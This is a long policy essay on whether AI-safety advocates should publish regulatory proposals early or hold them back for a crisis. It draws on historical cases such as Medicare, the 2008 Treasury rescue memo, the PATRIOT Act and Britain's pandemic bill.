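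A group that holds back a proposal has to judge whether a policy window is the right one to use. Leicht concluded in December 2024 that the window after ChatGPT's release had been too small for what policy groups tried to do with it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced on September 9 that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. A group that had been saving its draft would have had to decide whether to believe him that the window was open, and whether a better opportunity would come along.

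The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejects advice to "hoard status and credibility points." It says many people at other organizations agree with it in private but give a watered-down message in public. MIRI accepts that officials may discount it or stop inviting it for a while, and expects to keep a reputation for straight talk.

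It is unclear who is right about the average official, but MIRI has the better answer for what happens after a crisis. An organization that asked for inspections years earlier can point to its record, while one that asked only for incident reporting and then produces a finished inspection treaty will have to explain why it never mentioned the treaty before.

Staying quiet also leaves people out of practice. In a discussion titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one contributor describes cutting back on technical work in 2022 to write introductory documents and do outreach, because they guessed that public interest was about to rise. Even this contributor's group did not start its newsletter until 2023.

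### Early drafts fix details that later turn out wrong

In 2023 a careful drafter might have proposed a limit on AI training runs above 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Leicht's essay on movements cites this threshold and a pause at the level of GPT-4 as demands that would be unworkable by late 2025. By then, developers had changed how they divided computing power between training models and running them, and Chinese models had become more competitive.

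Wrong numbers in a proposal are easy to correct while it is private, but harder once thousands of people have campaigned for them, because supporters can see a change of demand as a betrayal. Leicht compares AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. No comparable figure exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. On this argument, drafters should wait until they know more, because the right details will change and publication makes people cling to the old ones.

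The risk that a threshold will go out of date is a good reason not to build a campaign around a number, but a much weaker reason to keep a draft secret. The threshold will go out of date just as fast in an unpublished draft, where fewer people will notice. The drafters may then discover the mistake during the crisis itself, while legislators are waiting for the text.

Drafters can avoid most of the problem by publishing the structure of a law and letting a regulator set the numbers. A bill could create an agency, give it the power to stop dangerous training runs, and require it to revise the threshold every six months. Chatham House's modules would work similarly for treaties. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, published by the research institute LawAI, also recommends that governments adopt low-cost safety measures immediately and leave the harder decisions for later.

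Leicht's alternative to a pause also leaves the details until last. Governments would first require transparency and protect whistleblowers, then build up independent auditing, and only then write narrower rules for whatever problems the auditors found. Nobody would have to keep those rules secret beforehand, because they wouldn't have been written yet.

### Announcing a limit can start a race to beat it

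A finance ministry that plans to devalue its currency normally tells nobody beforehand, since anyone who knew would sell the currency first. Some AI proposals might need similar secrecy. If Congress were likely to ban training runs above a certain size starting in January, companies would have a reason to start their largest runs in December. They could also buy extra chips or move equipment abroad.

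Companies will rush to act before a proposal takes effect only if it limits something they can do more of in advance and they believe it will probably become law. In those cases, the government should announce the limit and bring it into force at the same time. This argument applies to caps on computing power, export controls and bans on building data centers, but not to a new inspectorate or a reporting rule, because companies gain little by rushing to finish before one exists.

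There is little evidence that publicity alone has this effect on AI. The people Freitas-Groff consulted in 2017 worried that regulation would drive AI development toward less careful developers. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht predicts that computing power, money and talent would regroup in other countries if the United States paused alone. Both are objections to adopting a limit in one country, and they apply whether or not anyone published the proposal years earlier.

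A think tank's paper is also unlikely to change a company's investment plans unless the company expects a government to act on it. Once a government does seem likely to act, legislators can remove most of the incentive to rush to act before the rule takes effect by backdating it. A law that Congress passes in June could apply to every training run that began after the bill's introduction in March. Tax laws sometimes work this way. The drafters would then need secrecy only until the bill was introduced, perhaps for a few weeks.

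Holding a proposal back until a crisis works poorly for treaties, even though an international pause is the proposal most likely to set off a race. Leicht points out that a single country outside the agreement could become the new center of AI development. The United States would therefore need many governments to agree, and Leicht doubts that it has enough influence over its allies or China to get that agreement quickly. Foreign ministries that first saw the text during the crisis would only then start negotiating.

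### How much has to stay private

The five arguments call for hiding different things from different people, and one of them doesn't require hiding anything.

| Reason for waiting | What has to stay private | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents would organize | The text and the plan to introduce it | Companies and their lobbyists |
| The first sponsors would give it a label | The names of the sponsors | Legislators and journalists |
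| The request sounds extreme | The advocate's support for it | Officials whose help the advocate needs now |
| Details will change | Nothing, as long as the numbers stay open | Nobody |
| Companies would race to beat the limit | The starting date and the exact limit | Companies and governments that could act first |

An advocate who worries only about credibility could let another organization publish the extreme proposal. MIRI says it deliberately speaks candidly because so many other groups have chosen to be diplomatic. An advocate who worries about labels could privately recruit a sponsor from each party and publish the text once both have agreed. This might take a year, but it doesn't depend on a disaster. Hiding both the text and the plan until a crisis makes most sense for a short, costly measure with powerful opponents, or for a limit that companies could avoid by acting before it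 takes effect.

A proposal held back for a crisis also has to stay secret. Schubert discusses the unilateralist's curse, in which one member of a group can make an irreversible decision for everyone, as when one guest gives away a surprise party. Suppose ten organizations have the same draft, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing or leaking it in any year. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95^10, or about 60%, over one year and 0.95^30, or about 21%, over three years.

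Showing the draft to more people improves it but makes a leak more likely. If it leaks, the drafters may face their opponents early anyway, with no public supporters and a document that makes them look as if they were waiting for a catastrophe.

### The democratic objection

Voters and affected groups cannot scrutinize a proposal they have not seen. Suppose Congress, a week after a disaster, passes a bill that lets the government switch off any AI system above a certain level of capability. A hospital may be using one of those systems to decide which patients need care first, and a man who cannot speak may be using another to talk to his family. Someone at an ordinary hearing would probably have asked for an exemption or a warning period, but a dozen specialists working in private may never have thought of either.

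Besides the risk of mistakes, another objection to holding proposals back is that people who have to live under a law have a claim to argue about it beforehand, even if their arguments would have changed nothing.

AI safety specialists may be particularly likely to miss what other people care about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Their worries included job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. According to the article, the AI safety community has historically feared that taking up such concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation. If people with that fear wrote an emergency bill alone, they might well ignore job losses and give the government new surveillance powers.

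A defender can reply that every bill begins as a private draft. Ministers and legislative staff often work on one for months, and nobody calls this undemocratic as long as the legislature sees the text before it votes. Private citizens have even less of a duty to publish their drafts than officials do. This reply is fair if the legislature then has time to hold hearings, but poor if the plan depends on legislators voting before anyone has read the bill carefully.

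Another answer is to debate the principle in public and keep only the clauses private. Voters could spend years arguing about whether the government should be able to shut down dangerous AI, so they would not be surprised when it asked for that power. This would meet part of the objection, but it would not solve the hospital's problem, which comes from the clauses.

The drafters could also catch more mistakes by showing the text in confidence to people unlike themselves, such as a union lawyer, a civil liberties group and a hospital administrator. But a few hand-picked reviewers cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, and each of them might leak the draft.

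Lobbyists read draft bills more closely than voters do, so some defenders of holding proposals back might say that publicity doesn't produce fair scrutiny. But keeping a bill from everyone is an odd remedy, because voters and small organizations lose their chance to comment, while large companies with staff in Washington can catch up within days.

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers with defined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. A legislature could debate and pass such powers in ordinary times, so a crisis would activate a law people had already seen. This largely answers the democratic objection, but the plans would no longer be secret.

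For a proposal that must wait for a crisis, the best safeguard is probably an expiry date. The emergency law would lapse after, say, twelve months unless the legislature held hearings and voted for it again. Affected groups would get their debate late, but while the law could still be changed. An expiry date works well for a temporary ban on large training runs, but is much less useful for a step that nobody can undo, such as ordering a company to delete a model's weights.

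## How long adopted ideas had circulated, and among whom

Governments have sometimes adopted a new policy within weeks of anyone proposing it, so years of circulation are not strictly necessary. In *Political Innovation in America* (1985), the political scientist Nelson Polsby examined the origins of eight American initiatives, including the Truman Doctrine of 1947 and the Medicare law of 1965, to learn how fast cases differ from slow ones.

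### Polsby's fast and slow cases

Polsby distinguishes acute from incubated policy innovations. People close to the decision conceive and adopt an acute innovation quickly. They work out the options as they decide, and the parties disagree relatively little. An incubated innovation takes years. People with no power to adopt it work out the options first, and politicians then encounter the idea in speeches, party platforms and hearings.

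Kirkus Reviews, in an unfriendly review of Polsby's book, lists three of his cases as acute and three as incubated. The other two, the National Science Foundation and the treaty banning most nuclear tests, took long enough to be closer to incubated than to acute.

| Initiative | Type | An early proposal | Adoption | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman Doctrine | Acute | February 1947, when Britain said it would stop aiding Greece and Turkey | May 1947 | 3 months |
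| Civilian control of atomic energy | Acute | Late 1945, in rival bills | August 1946 | Under a year |
| Community action programs | Acute | Late 1963, in White House planning | August 1964 | Under a year |
| Peace Corps | Incubated | 1960, in bills before Congress | March 1961 | About a year |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Incubated | 1931, in a bill for a national economic council | February 1946 | 15 years |
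| Medicare | Incubated | 1937, inside the Public Health Service | July 1965 | 28 years |
| National Science Foundation | Nearer incubated | July 1945, in a report to the president | May 1950 | 5 years |
| Nuclear test ban | Nearer incubated | April 1954, in a speech by India's prime minister | August 1963 | 9 years |

The Peace Corps can fairly be described as either a slow case or a fast one, because the general idea was decades old but the plan for this particular agency was about a year old. Kirkus Reviews objects that it counts as incubated only because Polsby traced it to much older ideas about national service. John F. Kennedy mentioned the idea to students at the University of Michigan in October 1960, noticed how much they liked it, and created the Peace Corps by executive order less than five months later.

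The fast cases had several things in common. Britain's decision gave the Truman administration only a few weeks to respond, and a small group of officials in the State Department and the White House wrote the response. Durant and Diehl's work suggests that presidents can also do more alone in foreign policy than at home.

The proposal for civilian control of atomic energy circulated publicly for months, rather than years, before Congress adopted it. This was partly because nobody outside a secret project could debate the question until August 1945, when the public learned that the atomic bomb existed. People then argued intensely about who should control it. The Army backed a bill that would have given officers a large role, scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress passed a civilian alternative in the summer of 1946.

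Community action programs paid local groups to run their own antipoverty projects. The Ford Foundation and a presidential committee on juvenile delinquency had been funding similar projects since the early 1960s, so officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration could look at working examples, much as Nixon's officials could with health maintenance organizations.

None of these three policies imposed large costs on an established industry, though Medicare did threaten doctors, who were organized and fought it for years. A proposal to halt advanced AI development resembles Medicare in threatening an organized group, even if a crisis gives it a deadline like the one the Truman Doctrine had.

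### When to start counting

How long the idea for Medicare had circulated before adoption depends heavily on which audience is counted. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round*, Thomas Parran of the Public Health Service suggested in 1937 that government health insurance begin with people who received Social Security, but nobody pursued it. In 1944 another official, Merrill Murray, made the same suggestion, probably without knowing about Parran's, and colleagues filed it and forgot it. In 1950 a third official, I. S. Falk, and his staff developed the plan again from scratch.

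The idea existed in government for thirteen years with no apparent benefit. Parran and Murray were not deliberately holding it back for a crisis, but their experience shows the risk of doing so, because a private draft is useless once everyone has forgotten it.

Falk's version did better because it reached people outside Social Security. Officials discussed it with interested groups in the spring of 1951, word leaked, and Oscar Ewing, who ran the agency that oversaw Social Security, presented it at a press conference that summer. (A chronology from the Social Security Administration dates Ewing's public proposal to February 1952.) Four members of Congress introduced it as a bill in April 1952, with little publicity and no real chance of passing, and the incoming Eisenhower administration opposed it.

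The main fight began in 1957, when the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions with 14 million members, made government health insurance its first legislative priority. Its task force redrafted the earlier bill and persuaded Representative Aime Forand to introduce it. The Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* describes the next eight years as continuous consultation, hearings and changes to the text.

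Medicare took 28 years to be adopted counting from Parran's suggestion, 14 from the first press conference, or 8 from the Forand bill. The 28-year figure is a very poor measure of public circulation, because hardly anyone knew about the idea for half of that time.

Even the eight years do not show that legislators needed that long to get used to the proposal. The House committee responsible for the bill held hearings in 1958 and 1959, then rejected it 17 to 8 in 1960. Its members had heard the arguments, and many of them disagreed. Much of what changed before 1965 was the balance of power in Congress, after Democrats won by a landslide in 1964. Historians therefore record as incubation some time that supporters spent waiting for votes.

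The Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 patent law, took even longer to be adopted, but with much less fighting. It let universities and small businesses own inventions they had made with federal money. *Policy Innovation* (Heaton, Hill and colleagues, 2000) traces its central idea to a 1945 report and says that people debated the idea for more than thirty years. Congress then passed the act with little debate. Industry and universities were almost unanimously in favor, and the opponents, who thought the public should own what it had paid for, had no organized group behind them.

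Those thirty years of argument reached mostly specialists, officials and the institutions that stood to gain patents. Voters are unlikely to have had strong views on the matter. Heaton and colleagues also describe a related 1986 law, which let federal laboratories do joint research with companies. A patent attorney and a former Senate aide developed the idea and worked on it with congressional staff for some years. The White House and most legislators paid little attention to technology policy at the time, which reduced controversy and made the work easier. Both laws are evidence for circulation among the people directly involved, but not for the claim that the general public must hear about a proposal first.

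### Old ideas inside fast laws

Galston and McElvein (2015), two Brookings scholars, later applied Polsby's distinction to the creation of government agencies. *Institutional innovation* lists seven ways in which Polsby thought innovations vary, including how quickly they happen, how far experts lead them, how visible the options are to the public beforehand, and whether those options exist before officials begin looking for a solution. These characteristics tend to vary together, which is why most cases fall near one of the two types.

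An idea adopted quickly in a crisis may already have circulated for years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, is a classic example of a crisis agency. Thousands of banks had closed by the time Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, and Congress created the FDIC that June. But several states had already tried insuring deposits, with mixed results, and members of Congress had made about 150 proposals for a federal version since 1886. Congress could adopt the idea within three months because it had already considered and rejected it repeatedly over almost fifty years.

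The idea for the Department of Homeland Security had a much shorter history. A national commission proposed the basic structure in early 2001, and Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill that March. Committees held hearings, but nothing more happened until the attacks of September 11. A Senate bill stalled in committee that autumn, President Bush sent Congress his own proposal in 2002, and the legislation became law that November, more than fourteen months after the attacks.

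Galston and McElvein call both agencies acute innovations, a label that describes how fast officials decided but gives little indication of how old the idea was. They argue that decision makers in a crisis must either use alternatives already developed or accept whatever emergency meetings produce. The homeland security plan was available before the attacks, but it had circulated publicly for only about half a year, mainly among people who followed national security.

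Galston and McElvein's slower cases include the Environmental Protection Agency. Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a best-selling book about pesticides, in 1962, and activists spent the rest of the decade building support. In 1969 the House passed a national environmental policy by 372 votes to 15, and Nixon created the agency in December 1970. The general public was an essential audience in this case. Galston and McElvein report that Nixon privately thought environmentalism was a fad, but signed the policy partly because so many voters wanted it and a likely presidential rival championed it. As with the Clean Air Act, however, voters were demanding action on a problem, not debating the design of a new agency.

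The Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress its own estimates of what policies will cost, was created without such a movement. A joint committee of Congress studied the budget process from 1972, and its recommendations became law in July 1974. The committee's proposal passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 386 to 23. Legislators wrote the proposal and were its main beneficiaries, so the only other person they had to persuade was the president, who could no longer stop them.

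### Matching the text of the Affordable Care Act

Case studies rely on somebody remembering or finding the earlier proposal, but a computer can search more widely. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) compared the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 906-page health insurance law, with every other bill of the 111th Congress (2009 and 2010).

The study split 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills into 119,704 distinct sections. This made 7.2 billion possible pairs, too many to compare closely. After removing the most common phrases, the study kept about 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five runs of ten words.

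They then used a method that biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences. It looks for passages that two sections share, even if the rest of each section is different. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched character subtracts 1. If one passage contains extra words, the method subtracts 5 points for the first extra character and half a point for each one after that. It can therefore still find a match when a drafter has changed a few words or inserted a phrase.

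Human readers examined 3,400 pairs and decided which ones shared a policy idea. The researchers defined this narrowly as wording that gives someone a legal power or duty, such as a rule that employers must give nursing mothers time to express milk. They used these judgments to set the passing score at 1,046 points, equivalent to about 523 identical characters in a row, or a fairly long paragraph. In tests, the method found 97% of the pairs the readers marked as shared ideas, but about a third of the pairs it picked were false alarms. Most of those shared only standard legal wording, and the researchers trained the software to exclude more of it before producing their final results.

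Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72%) matched a section of an earlier bill. The matches came from 204 bills, although the paper's discussion gives the number as 232. Only four of the 204 became law on their own.

The 72% is less impressive than it looks, because four of the matching bills were the main committee drafts of health reform, which the law would naturally resemble. A more useful figure is the 124 sections, or 29%, that matched other bills members had published before mid-September 2009, the study's date for the first of those committee drafts.

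Some of the adopted ideas came from opponents of the law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22% of the matching Senate bills, yet every Republican in Congress opposed the final law. One example is a bill on nursing homes by Senator Charles Grassley, who had worked on the subject since chairing a Senate committee on aging between 1997 and 2000. Democrats kept the bill's language after he announced that he would vote against the whole package. Wilkerson and colleagues suggest that they kept it because several Congresses had already examined it and it made sense. Grassley probably could not have passed it as a separate bill in a Democratic-controlled Congress.

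The study therefore gives good evidence that lawmakers reuse published text, and that a proposal can succeed after its own bill fails. It cannot show how many years the text had circulated, because the earliest bills it covers date from January 6, 2009, and the Senate passed its final version on December 24 of the same year. Even a section that had circulated for twenty years would show less than twelve months of history.

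Legislators had known about the individual mandate, the requirement that people buy health insurance, for at least seventeen years when Obama signed it into law in 2010. Republicans put it in bills in 1993 as an alternative to President Clinton's health plan, and Massachusetts adopted it in 2006 under a Republican governor, Mitt Romney. Romney said the idea had come from Newt Gingrich, who had got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Republicans in Congress still voted against the mandate in 2010, even though their party had first introduced it there and knew it well.

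### Four laws that followed a crisis

Laws passed in a crisis are a better test case for AI safety policy, because advocates on both sides expect to need a crisis. In each case below, a government used ideas that were already public.

| Law or agreement | Ideas already public | Crisis | Adoption | Crisis to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Senate bill, June 1933 | Poisonings by a liquid medicine, autumn 1937 | June 1938 | About 8 months |
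| USA PATRIOT Act | Requests to Congress, 1995–96 | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 days |
| Australia's firearms agreement | Proposals after two mass shootings in 1987 | Port Arthur shooting, April 28, 1996 | May 10, 1996 | 12 days |
| US cyber incident reporting law | Commission report, March 2020 | SolarWinds hack, December 2020 | March 2022 | 15 months |

The food and drug bill had been before Congress for four years when a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than a hundred people. Legislators knew the bill, and so did drug makers, advertisers and women's organizations, which had been lobbying over its clauses. Some of the public also knew about dangerous products, from a Food and Drug Administration exhibit that reporters called the "Chamber of Horrors" and from an exposé that became a best seller in 1933.

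Yet legislators added the Act's most famous requirement, that a company show a new drug to be safe before selling it, only after the poisonings, and it became law within months. The rule had a precedent, as the government had licensed vaccines and similar products since 1902. The case still counts against the strictest version of the circulation argument. Congress could more easily add a less familiar rule at the last moment because the rest of the bill was familiar.

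Proposals to expand surveillance powers had a more specialized audience. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress for broader wiretapping powers, including easier use of "roving" taps that follow a person from phone to phone. Congress left several of these powers out of its 1996 terrorism law, partly because civil liberties groups and some conservatives objected. gabsherm writes that surveillance proposals that had lacked enough political will became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11. The Justice Department, the judiciary committees and the groups that had opposed the proposals already knew about them, but most voters probably did not. Having known about them for years did not help the opponents much in 2001, when the Senate passed the Act by 98 votes to 1.

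Australia's agreement came fastest, twelve days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996. The federal, state and territory police ministers agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register all guns, and require every owner to have a genuine reason to own one. The ministers had been discussing uniform gun laws for years. After two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987, the premier of New South Wales, Barrie Unsworth, pressed for tighter laws but failed to get the other states to agree. He said that reform would take a massacre in Tasmania, and a few months later he lost an election in which gun owners campaigned against his government. A national committee on violence recommended stricter controls in 1990. Officials, the gun lobby and many ordinary voters had therefore known about these ideas for years before the shooting, and some states already had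 parts of them in force.

The cyber law, by contrast, drew on a recent report. Congress had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy against cyberattacks, and the commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before it became public that hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. The resulting law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. gabsherm says that it drew heavily on the commission's work. Four sitting members of Congress served on the commission, including both of its chairs, so some of the people who would vote on the idea had helped develop it. Technology and infrastructure companies also knew about the idea, and bargained over who would have to report and how soon. Probably few voters had heard of the commission.

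In these four cases, the longer an idea had been public before the crisis, the faster governments adopted it afterwards. Australia had discussed its gun laws for more than eight years and then took 12 days to adopt them, while the cyber recommendations had circulated for nine months and took another fifteen. The Department of Homeland Security fits the same pattern. As with health maintenance organizations, bargaining that had not happened beforehand had to happen afterwards. But the cases are few, and the crises differed. A mass shooting frightens people more than a stolen password does, and a meeting of police ministers can act faster than Congress. The starting dates are also debatable. California has required companies to tell people about stolen personal data since 2003, so the idea behind the cyber law was arguably much older.

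The four cases differ more in how long the ideas had circulated than in who knew them beforehand. In each, the officials who would decide on the law and the groups that would fight over it already knew most of its contents. gabsherm adds that the PATRIOT Act and the cyber law both came out of relationships inside government, which fits Klein's point about trust.

### The ideas that circulated and failed

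These cases have the same weakness as most research on Kingdon's framework, since they leave out the failures. Polsby's eight initiatives all succeeded.

National health insurance is a clear example of a long-debated idea that Congress did not adopt. Corning's *The Evolution of Medicare* dates the first health insurance bill in Congress to 1935. President Truman called for a national program repeatedly, doctors campaigned against it, and by 1950 officials thought the main bill had little chance of passing. Medicare was their smaller and cheaper substitute. Both ideas had well-known sponsors and decades of debate, but Congress adopted only the one that covered fewer people. Scope seems to have mattered more than familiarity here.

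Repeatedly introducing a proposal in Congress does not guarantee its adoption, even when the proposal is popular. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bipartisan Immigration Reform Report* (2025) analyzed more than 300 immigration bills and found that 15, or about 5%, became law. Members reintroduced bills on employment-based immigration more often than any other kind, and those bills had the strongest support from both parties, but none became law during the period studied.

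Political scientists have long known about this gap in their evidence. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, complain that most research looks at bills that passed or were unusually important. They instead drew a random sample of 60 proposals from the 1989–90 Congress, counting identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal. They traced each proposal across Congresses and found that most were on the agenda only briefly.

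Burstein and colleagues measured how long nearly the same bill kept coming back, while the histories of Medicare and the individual mandate follow a general idea through many different texts. An idea can last thirty years even if none of its bills lasts more than four, so comparing their result with Medicare doesn't show that the ideas that last are the ones that get adopted.

*Breaking Gridlock* (Volden and Wiseman, 2011) included failed proposals on a larger scale, examining every health policy that members of the House of Representatives proposed between 1973 and 2002. If someone added the date when each idea first appeared, a collection like this could show whether older ideas pass more often than new ones.

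There are really two comparisons to make, and they require four groups of proposals.

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Circulated openly | Counted in part, through studies of laws and of bills that passed | Counted in part, through bills that failed |
| Not circulated | A few case studies, but no count | Almost invisible |

Studies of successful laws cover only adopted ideas, so they can show what share of those ideas had circulated. An advocate needs to know what share of circulated ideas governments adopt, and how that compares with the share for ideas kept private. The first measure can seem to favor publishing even when private ideas succeed more often. Suppose advocates publish 1,000 proposals and 50 become law, while other advocates hold back 20 proposals and 2 become law. Of the 52 successes, 50 had circulated, or 96%, which seems like overwhelming evidence for publishing,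 but the held-back proposals were twice as likely to succeed, at 10% against 5%.

Counts of bills fill only the top row, because Congress publishes every bill that a member introduces. First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, counted 108,086 bills over several Congresses, of which 3.5% became law. Among the 450 House bills with at least 218 cosponsors, a majority of the House, 22% became law. Support among legislators is therefore a much better sign that a bill will pass than publication alone, although most bills with this much support still failed. The figures can't show that cosponsors cause a bill to succeed, since members like to cosponsor bills that already look likely to pass.

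The Solarium Commission's recommendations are one of the few lists of proposals that include both successes and failures. According to gabsherm, the government carried out roughly 80% of them within five years. That is far higher than 3.5%, but Congress had asked for the recommendations, and some of its members helped write them. An independent group publishing ideas about AI should not expect the same rate.

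The bottom row is much harder to fill because nobody keeps a register of unreleased drafts, and a group whose secret plan was not adopted has little reason to mention it. Parran's suggestion of 1937 and Murray's of 1944 are rare examples, and we know about them only because Medicare later became important enough for a historian to search the files.

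## What became of plans drafted in private and used in a crisis

Private plans are easier to study when a government wrote them, because officials later publish memoirs and give evidence to inquiries. The US Treasury had a bank rescue memo ready in 2008, and the British government had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic in 2020. West Germany kept secret emergency decrees during the Cold War but never used them.

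### The US Treasury's bank rescue memo

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the US Treasury began planning for a worse crisis. Two of its officials wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass". One of them, Swagel (2009), recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. The memo set out four options for a fund of about $500 billion. The government could buy the mortgage assets that banks were struggling to sell, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky home loans to reduce defaults.

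Officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed the drafts. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the memo's two authors to show the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, in April. They did not take it to Congress. The economy was still growing, and Swagel could not imagine legislators approving such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who were also on the Treasury team, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that a failed request might have set off the collapse they feared. This is an unusually good reason for secrecy, but it applies mainly to finance, where investors can withdraw their money the day they hear that the government expects banks to fail.

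The memo lay unused for about five months. Lehman Brothers, a much larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, went bankrupt on September 15, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets.

gabsherm writes that the Treasury had drafted those three pages months before the crisis. That seems to confuse the bill with the memo. A timeline in Swagel's account puts the drafting of the legislation after the failures of Lehman and AIG, and Treasury staff were still going through their options late on the night of September 17. Jester and colleagues date the bill to September 18 instead of September 20, but that is also after Lehman's bankruptcy. The contents changed a good deal between the memo and the law.

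| | Memo, March–April 2008 | Three-page bill, September 2008 | Law, October 3, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | $500 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion, released in stages |
| What the Treasury could do | Four options, including buying bank shares | Buy mortgage-related assets | Buy mortgage-related assets, or any other financial instrument if stability required it |
| Checks on the Treasury | Not yet a legal text | Reports to Congress, but no review by courts | A special inspector general, an oversight panel and government auditors |

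The clause barring court review caused an uproar. Swagel says the Treasury meant the three pages as an opening offer, and he considers their brevity a communications mistake. Congress added oversight and bargained over bankers' pay, but on September 29 the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell 8.8% that day and lost more than $1 trillion. Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it. The process had taken thirteen days, and the market's reaction to the first vote probably helped the bill pass the second.

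The Treasury then changed its mind about how to spend the money. It had planned to buy mortgage assets at auction, but there were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price, and advisers said even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Buying bank shares was quicker. It also made the money go further, Jester and colleagues explain, because a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend another $8 to $12, while a dollar spent on assets buys only a dollar's worth. On October 13, ten days after the law passed, the heads of the nine largest American banks agreed to sell shares to the government. In November, Paulson called off the auctions.

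The Treasury eventually used an option that had been in the private memo since the spring but that Paulson had not put to Congress. According to Swagel, Paulson held it back because opponents would have called it nationalization, no House Republican would have voted for it, and Democrats would not have passed it without Republican votes. If Swagel is right, this is the best evidence in any of these cases for keeping an option private.

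The switch from buying assets to putting capital into banks also looks a lot like deception. Swagel insists that Paulson intended to buy assets when he went to Congress. But Jester and colleagues report that before the House's second vote, Paulson had already told President Bush that the government would probably have to inject capital. So legislators voted on a plan its sponsors had begun to doubt, and some later complained of a bait and switch.

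The rescue worked fairly well. The extra interest that banks charged to lend to one another, a common measure of fear in the banking system, fell from about 3.5 percentage points to 1. Jester and colleagues say the share purchases had few losses and earned taxpayers a profit overall. They helped design the program, so they are not neutral, but the Obama administration also kept the Treasury office that ran it. They concede that the program quickly became unpopular and remains controversial.

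Because of the memo, officials had already argued about the main choices, which must have saved time in the week after Lehman failed. But five months of private preparation had not produced a workable auction or the terms for buying shares. The staff wrote those terms almost from scratch in four days in October. Meanwhile, academic economists were calling publicly for the government to buy shares, and Swagel says this helped the Treasury defend its change of plan.

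The secrecy also did harm. Since Congress would act only in an emergency, Paulson and Bernanke had to wait until they could truthfully say that the economy was close to collapse, and then say so on television. Swagel thinks this must have contributed to the sudden halt in spending by families and businesses that autumn, though he cannot say how much.

### Britain's pandemic bill

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic that involved more than 950 people. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) lists a free-standing Pandemic Influenza Bill among the results. The health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planners led the work, with help from other departments.

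Officials across government knew about the draft but did not publish it, and it was at most three and a half years old when they needed it. The contents pages of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), in a version dated January 21, list 22 clauses. Most would have relaxed rules that an overstretched country might be unable to follow. The bill would have let retired nurses return to work quickly, doctors handle deaths with less paperwork, councils skip some assessments of people who needed care, and ministers close schools. The list has no clause on banning gatherings, ordering people to stay at home, postponing elections or paying the wages of people who could not work.

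By March 9, 2020, the draft had become the basis for a new Covid-19 bill, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) told colleagues in a Cabinet Office note, *Covid-19*. Departments were reconsidering measures they had earlier discarded and asking what else this virus might require. The public first read an outline of the bill on March 17, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus bill* (2020). Ministers introduced the bill, which was more than 340 pages long, on March 19. The House of Commons passed it without a vote, and it became law on March 25. Swinson (2023), a senior health official, later told the public inquiry that an emergency necessarily limits how fully a department can assess a law's effects, although her department did publish an analysis of how this one would affect different groups.

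The 22 clauses prepared in advance had mixed results. Thousands of former nurses joined a temporary register. But only eight English councils used the power to relax care assessments, and the government never brought the changes to mental health law into force in England.

Officials added many of the most important provisions during those few weeks in March. According to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, ministers used the Act to set up the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Another late addition, a power to detain people who might be infectious, went badly. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases that the police had charged under the Act and found that every charge was wrong. A few months of consultation, for which there was no time, might have produced clearer instructions for the police.

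The day after the Coronavirus Act passed, ministers imposed England's stay-at-home lockdown by making regulations under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had openly added the relevant powers to that law in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, a generally hostile assessment, Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021) call the Coronavirus Act shabbily drafted and conclude that the government made fairly modest use of it.

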